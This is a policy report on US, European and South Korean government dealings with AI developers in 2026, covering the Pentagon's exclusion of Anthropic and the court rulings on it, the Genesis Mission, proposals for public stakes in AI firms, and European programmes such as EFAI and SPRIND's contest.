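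Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. The company sued in two courts, with opposite results.

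| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Supply chain risks in federal procurement |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | Suspended the exclusion (26 March 2026) | Refused to suspend the exclusion (8 April) |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic (27 August) | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one (25 September) |

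In court, the main question was whether Anthropic could endanger military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no technical means of doing so, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might put hidden faults into a future version. But a new version reached military users only after the Pentagon and cloud companies had tested it, and Judge Lin found no explanation in the record of why those tests would be inadequate.

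She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's First Amendment right to free speech. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. Michael's emails weakened the government's case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the exclusion, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

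The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the Pentagon's side in Washington, makes a broader argument for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's power to withhold vital technology or put conditions on it creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is a reasonable concern for a military planner, but it applies to any developer that sells access under conditions, and the Pentagon could meet it by choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin said it was free to do.

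The appeals court gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk under the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

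The two main rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. But it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on dealings with Anthropic, and the agencies covered by Judge Lin's ruling cannot carry out the president's order.

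On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

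The government has treated Anthropic inconsistently. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding security flaws. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, then began to deploy it, according to news reports. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic in September, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

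The Pentagon's threat put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than its contract was worth. Anthropic told the California court that the measures challenged there would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because defence contractors and related customers would leave. The government's lawyers later interpreted the exclusion under section 3252 more narrowly. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even to write software for a military system under a general licence, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor that depended on the Pentagon might still have avoided Claude because of the risk.

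The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Reuters reported that in spring 2026 it reached agreements with seven AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar rule for its own contracts. According to the law-firm blog Subject to Inquiry (2026), the draft clause would give agencies a non-exclusive licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. The system would not be allowed to refuse work on the basis of the supplier's own policies. The supplier would keep its base model and would not have to retrain it. The clause would therefore give the government wider use of a model without limiting anyone else's use.

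### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) says it aims to double the country's scientific productivity by giving researchers AI, supercomputers and federal data. The programme began at the department, which has 17 national laboratories, and more than 15 federal agencies now contribute.

In July 2026 the White House announced over $5 billion of public commitments to the Genesis Mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Much of this money was for later years. The Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion in the next, according to GovCon Wire. The National Science Foundation promised $380 million for 20 automated laboratories, to be set up with the non-profit Astera Institute, and up to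 $100 million for datasets that AI systems can use.

The Department of Energy offered $293 million in its first call for research teams (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). It chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to Skinner (2026). Skinner puts the funding for these projects at up to $5 billion, but that seems to be the total for all the agencies. If the teams share the $293 million, the average is about $1 million each. That could pay for research with AI or for training a small scientific model, but not for training a frontier model.

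### What the companies give and receive

Companies have also contributed to the Genesis Mission. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters (2025) reported that Nvidia was to provide computing platforms and AI models for scientific simulations, while Microsoft and Google offered cloud services and AI tools. In February 2026 the department set up a consortium for its partners. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the members had pledged more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, staff expertise and some direct funding by July 2026.

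In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The chip makers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, together more than three-fifths of the total. OpenAI pledged $200 million, equal to the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. The October figure may include some of the pledges from July.

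Credits cost the developer less than their face value. If a developer normally charges $100 for computing that costs it $50 to provide, a pledge of $200 million in credits costs it at most $100 million, and less if scientists leave some of the credits unused. A laboratory that would otherwise have paid full price still saves the face value of the credits it uses.

The companies get access to researchers whose difficult problems can test their products, and to teams that receive public money. The Department of Energy required large teams applying for the $293 million to include a private partner. Wilkinson reported that companies were the most common kind of participant in the winning teams, although they lead few of them. The consortium also helps members find partners and tells them about new funding, according to a Department of Energy presentation (2026).

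Chip makers may gain further orders, since AMD and Nvidia are already working with the Department of Energy on new supercomputers. Developers may gain customers if scientists build their work around one company's tools and then have to pay once the credits run out. Laboratory data could be even more valuable, because few companies can produce measurements from a fusion experiment or a particle accelerator. Whether a company may train its commercial models on such data depends on the agreement for each project. The executive order directed the department to set clear policies on who owns the results and who may license them.

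### Do laboratory scientists get better models?

Scientists in the programme get resources that the public does not, such as supercomputers and unpublished data. About 278 teams are to use the Genesis platform, which combines AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) with high-performance computing, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). But these scientists may be using the same models as any paying customer. The public announcements promise "access to foundational AI models", but not to models that are unavailable elsewhere.

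Google has offered the laboratories access that is closer to priority use. In December 2025 its AI division, Google DeepMind, promised scientists at all 17 national laboratories accelerated access to some of its research tools. The first was AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. Google had introduced it for selected testers earlier that year.

OpenAI agreed in January 2025, before the Genesis Mission began, to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories were to share it. OpenAI sold the same series of models to the public, but the arrangement let the researchers use the model in a secure setting. Government evaluators receive unreleased models under separate testing agreements, but this access does not extend to laboratory research.

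## Government ownership stakes in AI companies

In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI all suggested giving the American public part-ownership of the leading AI companies, with stakes ranging from 5 to 50 per cent of a company. By early December none of these suggestions appeared to have given the US government shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Ordinary shares would not have given it earlier use of new models, because they carry a claim on a company's profits, not its products.

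### The proposals of June 2026

On 5 June Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the AI companies. Deutscher reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) that the White House had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and the returns might fund a dividend for American households. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

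The plan resembled one OpenAI had published in April. Its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

Trump's officials had not agreed on what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted. There was no legal mechanism for such a transfer, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

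Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June. Under his bill, AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their shares, which a new federal fund would hold. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares to block decisions they thought harmful. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, according to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reported that Sanders also wanted equal government representation on the companies' boards.

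*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5 per cent annual payout would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. That payout would total $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Because companies normally pay the same dividend on every share, they would have to pay out $700 billion in total to send $350 billion to a fund with half the shares. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

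The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's position

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. The government would hold the shares through a public fund and pay nothing for them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI wanted its rivals to give similar stakes. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, Tom's Hardware reported.

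The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At the time, the White House was also deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models.

Anthropic had supported the general idea of public ownership in an earlier paper on economic policy, whose proposals included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. He also mentioned "universal capital accounts", which would give people investments of their own. But a source told Reuters in early July that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake (PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government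 Stake in Firm* (2026)).

In October Anthropic set up its own fund instead. It committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval, and its board may add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. The fund might give money to non-profits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The percentage matches OpenAI's offer, but Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the government gets no shares, votes or income from it. Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026) linked the pledge to growing public hostility towards AI.

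Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same time. The US government did not buy shares in the private sale. Some public money was already invested in Anthropic through pension plans, and Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that several of the largest public plans stood to gain from the listing. Teachers and police officers may therefore benefit from Anthropic's growth through their pensions before any national fund exists.

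### What 5 per cent is worth and who gets the money

In July, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation of $852 billion. The same stake in Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion when it went public in November (Cirrone and Chu, *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, 2026), which made a 5 per cent stake worth about $65 billion. Its share price has moved a good deal since then, and each 10 per cent change from the debut price changes the value of that stake by about $6.5 billion.

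How much of this money reaches the developer depends on how the government gets the shares.

| How the government gets shares | Who receives its money | What happens to other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| The company donates new shares | Nobody, because it pays nothing | They own a smaller part of the same company |
| Shareholders hand over shares as a tax | Nobody | They lose the shares they hand over |
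| It buys new shares from the company | The company | They own a smaller part of a company with more cash |
| It buys existing shares from an investor | The investor | Their holdings stay the same |

Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.3 trillion and donates enough new shares to give the government 5 per cent. The company gains no cash, and the other shareholders' part falls in value from $1,300 billion to $1,235 billion. If the government instead buys 5 per cent in new shares at the market price, it pays $68.4 billion:

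payment = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 × $1,300 billion = $68.4 billion

The company is then worth $1,368.4 billion, and the other shareholders' stake is still worth $1,300 billion. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the payment would cover its computing costs for nearly 21 months.

OpenAI's offer and Sanders's tax would not finance AI development, but the government has paid for shares in other industries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in return for shares. The government got its 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, so Intel gained less new money than the deal's total value.

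The same thing can happen with private investors. Google and AMD paid Anthropic $12.5 billion for shares in November, but this reduced what they had already agreed to provide later by the same amount, as Zinner explained in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Anthropic got the money sooner and without the original conditions. About $2 billion of the total from the November sales went to existing shareholders who were selling.

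### What a shareholder can demand

A shareholder receives dividends only if the company's board decides to pay them. A fast-growing developer would probably rather spend the money on chips. A government that needs income sooner has to sell some of its shares, which Sanders's fund could not do.

The government would also have little influence over Anthropic through its votes, because the founders' special share gives them a majority. Holders of ordinary Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote. Amazon and Google own about 28 per cent of the company in non-voting Class N shares. If the government had 5 per cent of the company in Class A shares, it would have about 3.5 per cent of the general vote:

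49.9 × 5 ÷ (100 − 28) ≈ 3.5

That vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner, and the independent trust elects the other four. Even a holder of half the company's ordinary stock could not outvote the founders unless Sanders's tax also applied to their special share, which has no claim on profits.

A listed company has to publish regular accounts, so the government could learn much of what it wanted to know without owning shares. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can also ask to inspect certain records for a purpose connected with their investment, mostly formal documents such as board minutes and financial statements. This right does not allow them to test an unreleased model.

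The government would need a contract to use a model before others do, and the company's directors would have to be able to justify that contract to the other shareholders. Amazon and Google own far more than 5 per cent of Anthropic but do not have exclusive use of Claude. Zinner found that the contracts of Anthropic's suppliers give them rights that their shares do not, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent.

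Microsoft obtained wide access to OpenAI's technology along with its investment. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI and kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Shares alone would not have given Microsoft these rights. It negotiated them over several years in which OpenAI depended on its money and computing. The US government would have less to bargain with if it accepted donated shares, because the developer would need nothing from it in return, except perhaps gentler regulation.

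### Special shares and board seats

A government can have more power than the size of its stake suggests if the company issues it a "golden share", which lets its owner block certain decisions. US Steel gave one to the White House to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions.

A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a move abroad, a merger with a rival or the publication of model weights. The veto alone would not let the government use the company's models. But if the government also had a contract for unreleased models, it could use a new model while vetoing its public release. The government would then have nearly exclusive use, at least until a rival released a model as good.

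A director appointed by the government would probably hear about unreleased models, but directors have a duty to act in the company's interest and normally have to keep its secrets. The director could argue for giving an agency early access but could not order it alone, and might not be free to tell the agency what to ask for.

In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Reuters reported. The board seat gave the state more say in the subsidiary's decisions than a 1 per cent shareholder would ordinarily have.

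### State investors in other countries

Foreign governments already own shares in American AI developers through their investment funds. GIC of Singapore and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, and MGX, a fund linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, backed OpenAI's record funding round, according to AI Fire. These investors helped finance AI development by paying for their shares, which OpenAI's proposed gift to Washington would not do. None is publicly known to have obtained a model before other customers, although their agreements with the developers are mostly private.

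Investment from the Gulf has sometimes come with computing sites. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati technology company that had helped to found MGX. The site may give the country jobs, faster service and some bargaining power over OpenAI. But OpenAI might have built there even without MGX as an investor, because Abu Dhabi had cheap energy, land and money for construction. The project also depended on the US government allowing the export of the chips.

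Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, agreed in November 2025 to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI and to make xAI's Grok models available across Saudi Arabia. It announced a $3 billion investment in xAI a few months later. The investment may have been part of the same negotiations, but because it was announced after the data centre deal, it is weak evidence that buying shares in an AI company helps a country get a data centre.

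Amodei has described how investors could gain influence without any formal right. In a 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, he accepted the idea of raising money in the Gulf but worried that the prospect of more money in later rounds would make it harder to refuse those investors' other requests. This influence would matter most for a developer that had to raise money every year. A government that received a single gift of shares would not gain influence this way, because it would have no further payment to withhold.

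Chinese cities have invested in AI developers partly to attract business. In March 2025 state-backed funds in Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) for Z.ai, then usually known as Zhipu. State-owned investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu followed with 500 million and 300 million yuan. Z.ai said the Hangzhou money would help it serve the surrounding region's economy. A few months later it published the weights of its GLM-4.5 models for anyone to download, so the cities did not get exclusive use of them. The cities may still have benefited from local offices, staff and services adapted to their companies.

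### The argument over public ownership

Supporters of public stakes argue that the public should share in the gains from AI. Sanders's reason is that developers trained their models on books, pictures and other work by millions of people. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes a future in which machines produce more of the wealth and workers earn less of it, so that people without shares fall behind. Stakes could also be profitable. Intel's share price rose nearly 400 per cent in less than a year after the government took its stake, although other chip makers' shares also rose.

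A 5 per cent stake would not make much difference to most households. In Anthropic, that stake would be worth $65 billion. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of that value each year, it would distribute $3.25 billion, or about $10 for each American. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, at its July value, would add about $6. The government would need far larger stakes or much higher share prices to replace lost wages.

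The main objection is that the government would profit from companies it regulates. Axios pointed out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of an OpenAI model. If a long delay cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by a tenth, the government's 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion in value. Officials might allow the release of a dangerous model to avoid that loss, or people might suspect them of doing so even if they had decided on the merits.

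The government already profits from the companies it regulates by taxing them. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the government could eventually collect more from a profitable developer in tax than in dividends on a 5 per cent stake. But taxes reflect a whole year's profits, while a share price can fall within minutes of a regulator's announcement, so a stake would make the financial cost of each decision much more visible.

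If the government took equal stakes in all the large developers, as OpenAI suggested, it would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers in which it owned nothing. David Sherman of io.net, a company that rents out computing power, told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would hurt competition by giving one company the government's "stamp of approval".

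The government could also separate ownership from regulation by having an independent fund hold non-voting shares, like Anthropic's Class N, and leaving decisions about model releases to another agency. Sanders would reject this arrangement because he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments. His commissioners would have to promote public safety and keep the fund financially sound, and those goals could conflict if a profitable model were dangerous.

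Critics of the 2026 proposals also question the companies' motives. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to gain favour with the administration. Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund to bail out AI companies, but the government might still find it hard to let a company fail if millions of people expected a dividend from it.

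Some critics would tax the companies more instead of having the government own shares in them, for example by taking a percentage of their income or charging a tax on every token. A token tax would raise money even from a developer that made no profit. But it would make AI more expensive to use, whereas a gift of shares would mainly cost the existing shareholders.

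## Publicly funded model programmes in Europe and South Korea

European governments and South Korea are supporting the development of new AI models with computing time, money awarded through contests, and advance orders for computing capacity. In return, they mostly want developers to publish their models or keep their work in the region. Germany's innovation agency can also ask for the right to use the results it pays for, but it cannot keep them from anyone else.

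### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory for open research. Governments will give it time on public computers, and private partners will invest in it. It has over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

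The private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, an average of €160 million a year (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Some of it may not be cash. The American chip maker AMD is a founding partner, and *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026) counts technology contributions towards the total.

The public contribution is reportedly 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). A GPU is the type of chip most developers use to train AI, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour. Dividing by the number of hours in a year gives the number of chips that would have to run without a break:

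100,000,000 ÷ (24 × 365) ≈ 11,400 chips

The governments would have to set aside rather more than that, because chips fail and machines need maintenance.

Denain and Wu assumed rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for training runs. At those rates, this computing time would cost $150 million to $300 million a year, and over five years it could be worth at least as much as the private pledges. The reported total of just over €1 billion therefore seems low, unless the partners valued the public computing time well below market rent or counted only part of it.

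The allowance is small compared with the "gigafactories", very large AI data centres that the EU wants to support. Their chip numbers come from E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*.

| Computing | Number of AI chips |
|---|---|
| EFAI's allowance, spread evenly over the year | About 11,400 |
| Each of four smaller EU gigafactories (planned) | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| Each of three larger EU gigafactories (planned) | 40,000 to 100,000 |
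| Stargate Norway, a private data centre in Narvik | 100,000 |
| xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, as of 2025 | About 200,000 |

The figure for Stargate Norway comes from The Good Lobby, a campaign group. EFAI would have less than half as many chips as the smallest gigafactory and about a seventeenth as many as xAI had in one cluster in 2025. These comparisons are rough, because a new chip can do several times as much work as one from a few years ago.

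The allowance would still be enough to train a large model. On chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at a quarter of that speed, 100 million hours would provide 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, more than five times as many, to train Grok 4 in 2025. Faster chips would narrow the gap, but EFAI could match such a run only by using most of its computing time on one model, which would leave less time for the many other ideas a research laboratory needs to try.

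Its plans do point towards research on new kinds of AI. Le Fil IA mentions untried designs, such as models of the physical world. According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, early priorities for the planned European laboratory also included AI agents, robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

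EFAI seems to have grown out of a French and German plan for a European Frontier AI Initiative, which was due to start in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, warned in its analysis of the plan, *Frontier AI initiative*, that the cost of developing a frontier model was increasing 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, the cost more than doubles in the eight months between the end of that quarter and EFAI's launch in December.

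### Who would use EFAI's results first

If EFAI publishes its results openly, the seven governments can use them at the same time as everyone else. Partners might still learn of them earlier. For example, an AMD engineer who worked with EFAI's researchers could know about a promising method months before publication. A government that wanted a similar advantage could place its own staff in the laboratory or negotiate a period of early use in the partnership agreement.

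Products developed from the research may also be less open than the research itself. The earlier plan, as quoted by CFG, was to hand over promising projects to companies once "private capital can take over". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the seven-country launch as a way to foster European start-ups. A start-up could take a published method, train a much larger model with investors' money and sell access to it. The governments would then be ordinary customers for the most capable version, even though they had helped pay for the research behind it.

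CFG also wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive research, including work with both civilian and military uses, and to guard against spies. Such research would be hard to combine with full openness. If EFAI took it on, the governments might see some results that the public did not, which would be closer to exclusive use than anything an open laboratory normally does.

### SPRIND's contest for new laboratories

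SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is spending €125 million on the Next Frontier AI Challenge, a contest meant to create three European laboratories that can compete internationally. Teams from more than 30 countries applied, and SPRIND (2026) named the ten finalists in July. Three teams are from Germany, two each from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and France, and one from Italy. Some of their founders used to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

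The contest runs for two years, and a jury eliminates teams after each stage. The dates and requirements below come from SPRIND's presentation for applicants, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026).

| Stage | Teams | Most each team can get | Total | What teams should have by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (to February 2027) | 10 | €3 million | €30 million | First evidence that the idea works, such as a paper and experimental models |
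| 2 (to October 2027) | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million | An improvement of 5 to 10 times on relevant measures |
| 3 (to July 2028) | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | A working prototype, users testing it and a long-term supply of computing |

A team that reaches the last stage can receive €26.5 million in total, and SPRIND takes no shares in return. SPRIND pays the teams as they work, unlike the sponsor of an ordinary prize, so it bears much of the loss if an idea fails.

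After the contest, SPRIND will help each of the three winners try to raise €1 billion from public and private investors. That money is not in the contest's budget, as The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* points out, and it may not be raised. If it is, SPRIND's own contribution would be less than 3 per cent of the laboratory's total funding, and the new investors would probably have much more influence over the laboratory than SPRIND.

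### What SPRIND gets in return

The teams own what they develop. SPRIND can ask for a non-exclusive right to use the results, but only for its own purposes, according to its *FAQ* (2026) on intellectual property. SPRIND needs some rights of this kind to comply with EU state aid rules, which restrict subsidies to companies. Every team gets the same terms and cannot negotiate them.

SPRIND can also make a team deposit a copy of its results, so that the agency can still use them if the team goes bankrupt. For an AI laboratory, the deposit could include source code, data and model weights. This requirement is stronger in one respect than the American software rules, which give an agency rights in software without making the contractor deliver a copy.

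If a team does not commercialise its results within an agreed period, SPRIND can demand ownership of them free of charge or require the team to license them to other companies on fair terms. The right to require licensing lasts for three years after the agreement ends. These conditions press the teams to sell their work, whereas a funder that wanted exclusive use would ask them not to.

If a winner finished a prototype in July 2028, SPRIND could ask to use it, and the laboratory could keep selling it to everyone. If the laboratory then raised €1 billion and trained a much larger model in 2029, SPRIND's rights would probably cover at most any parts carried over from the prototype, because they are limited to results produced in the contest. The agency would have rights to an outdated model and would need a new contract for the best one. The German armed forces might not be able to use even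 the older model, because a right limited to SPRIND's "own use" seems too narrow to cover another part of the government.

SPRIND has not used the results of its earlier contests commercially, developed them further or bought them, except for open-source results. It seems to regard its usage rights mainly as a legal requirement and to care more about getting new companies started in Europe.

The contest requires each laboratory to have its effective headquarters in the EU, the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom or Israel, to keep the companies in Europe. A team may transfer ownership of its results if this raises no public-interest or security concerns and the new owner accepts the same obligations. These rules may matter because American companies have bought several of Europe's strongest AI companies. The Next Web cites DeepMind and the Finnish company Silo AI, which AMD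 bought. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the contest, wants Europeans to keep majority ownership of the new laboratories, but raising €1 billion may make that difficult.

### Gigafactories: buying computing capacity

The EU's largest AI programme pays for computing rather than for particular models. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the EU invited companies and public bodies to bid for support to build up to seven gigafactories. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027.

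The Commission estimated that each AI gigafactory would need at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Seven sites would therefore cost €28 billion to €35 billion, which fits the €30 billion usually given for the whole programme. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the EU could provide up to €500 million for each of the four smaller projects and up to €1 billion for each of the three larger ones, or €5 billion in total. Since the headline gives €10 billion in public funding, national governments would presumably add about as much again. Private investors would have to provide the remaining two-thirds of the programme's cost.

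Much of the public money will also not arrive for some time. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, a larger project can get up to €200 million from the EU in its first phase and another €800 million in its second. To qualify for the second phase, it must have at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful "AI factory". AI factories are existing EU centres that offer start-ups and small companies free support with public supercomputers. There are 19, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body.

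The public share pays for computing capacity. Open Future describes this as guaranteed demand, and it works much like the advance orders for coronavirus vaccines. Governments promise to buy part of the computing time before a site exists, which makes it easier for the company to borrow the rest. The company sells the remaining time to other customers.

If governments bought a third of the time on a gigafactory with 60,000 chips, they would have the equivalent of 20,000 chips, or about 175 million chip-hours a year, to share among universities, start-ups and public laboratories. That is almost twice EFAI's whole allowance.

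The governments would not own models that others trained at the site. A company using the private part would only have to pay for its use. For the public part, the governments could set conditions, such as publication of the weights or early testing by a public agency. They would have the most influence over developers that could not afford to buy the same computing time commercially.

Gigafactories would place more computing under European law, but Stan notes that their chips will still come from American companies. The European Commission hopes that predictable demand will encourage European companies to design AI processors and, "in due course", to manufacture them. Until then, the US government could delay an expansion by refusing export licences for new chips, although chips already installed would keep working.

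### EUROPA and other open models

The EUROPA consortium is developing an open model with public support. Its public funders get the same right to use the finished version as everyone else, as France did when it supported BLOOM.

The EU has also used contests to get open models. In 2024 four companies won its Large AI Grand Challenge and shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time. They had to either release their models for at least non-commercial use or publish their research findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, used about 2 million hours on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland to train a model with 30 billion parameters, which it published in September 2025.

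Tilde designed the model to handle smaller European languages better than systems trained mainly on English. It may therefore help a government that wants a good model for Latvian or Lithuanian documents, even if the model is far from the frontier in programming or mathematics. Tilde's total allowance was a fiftieth of what EFAI should receive in a year. EuroHPC and the Commission launched a second competition in February 2026.

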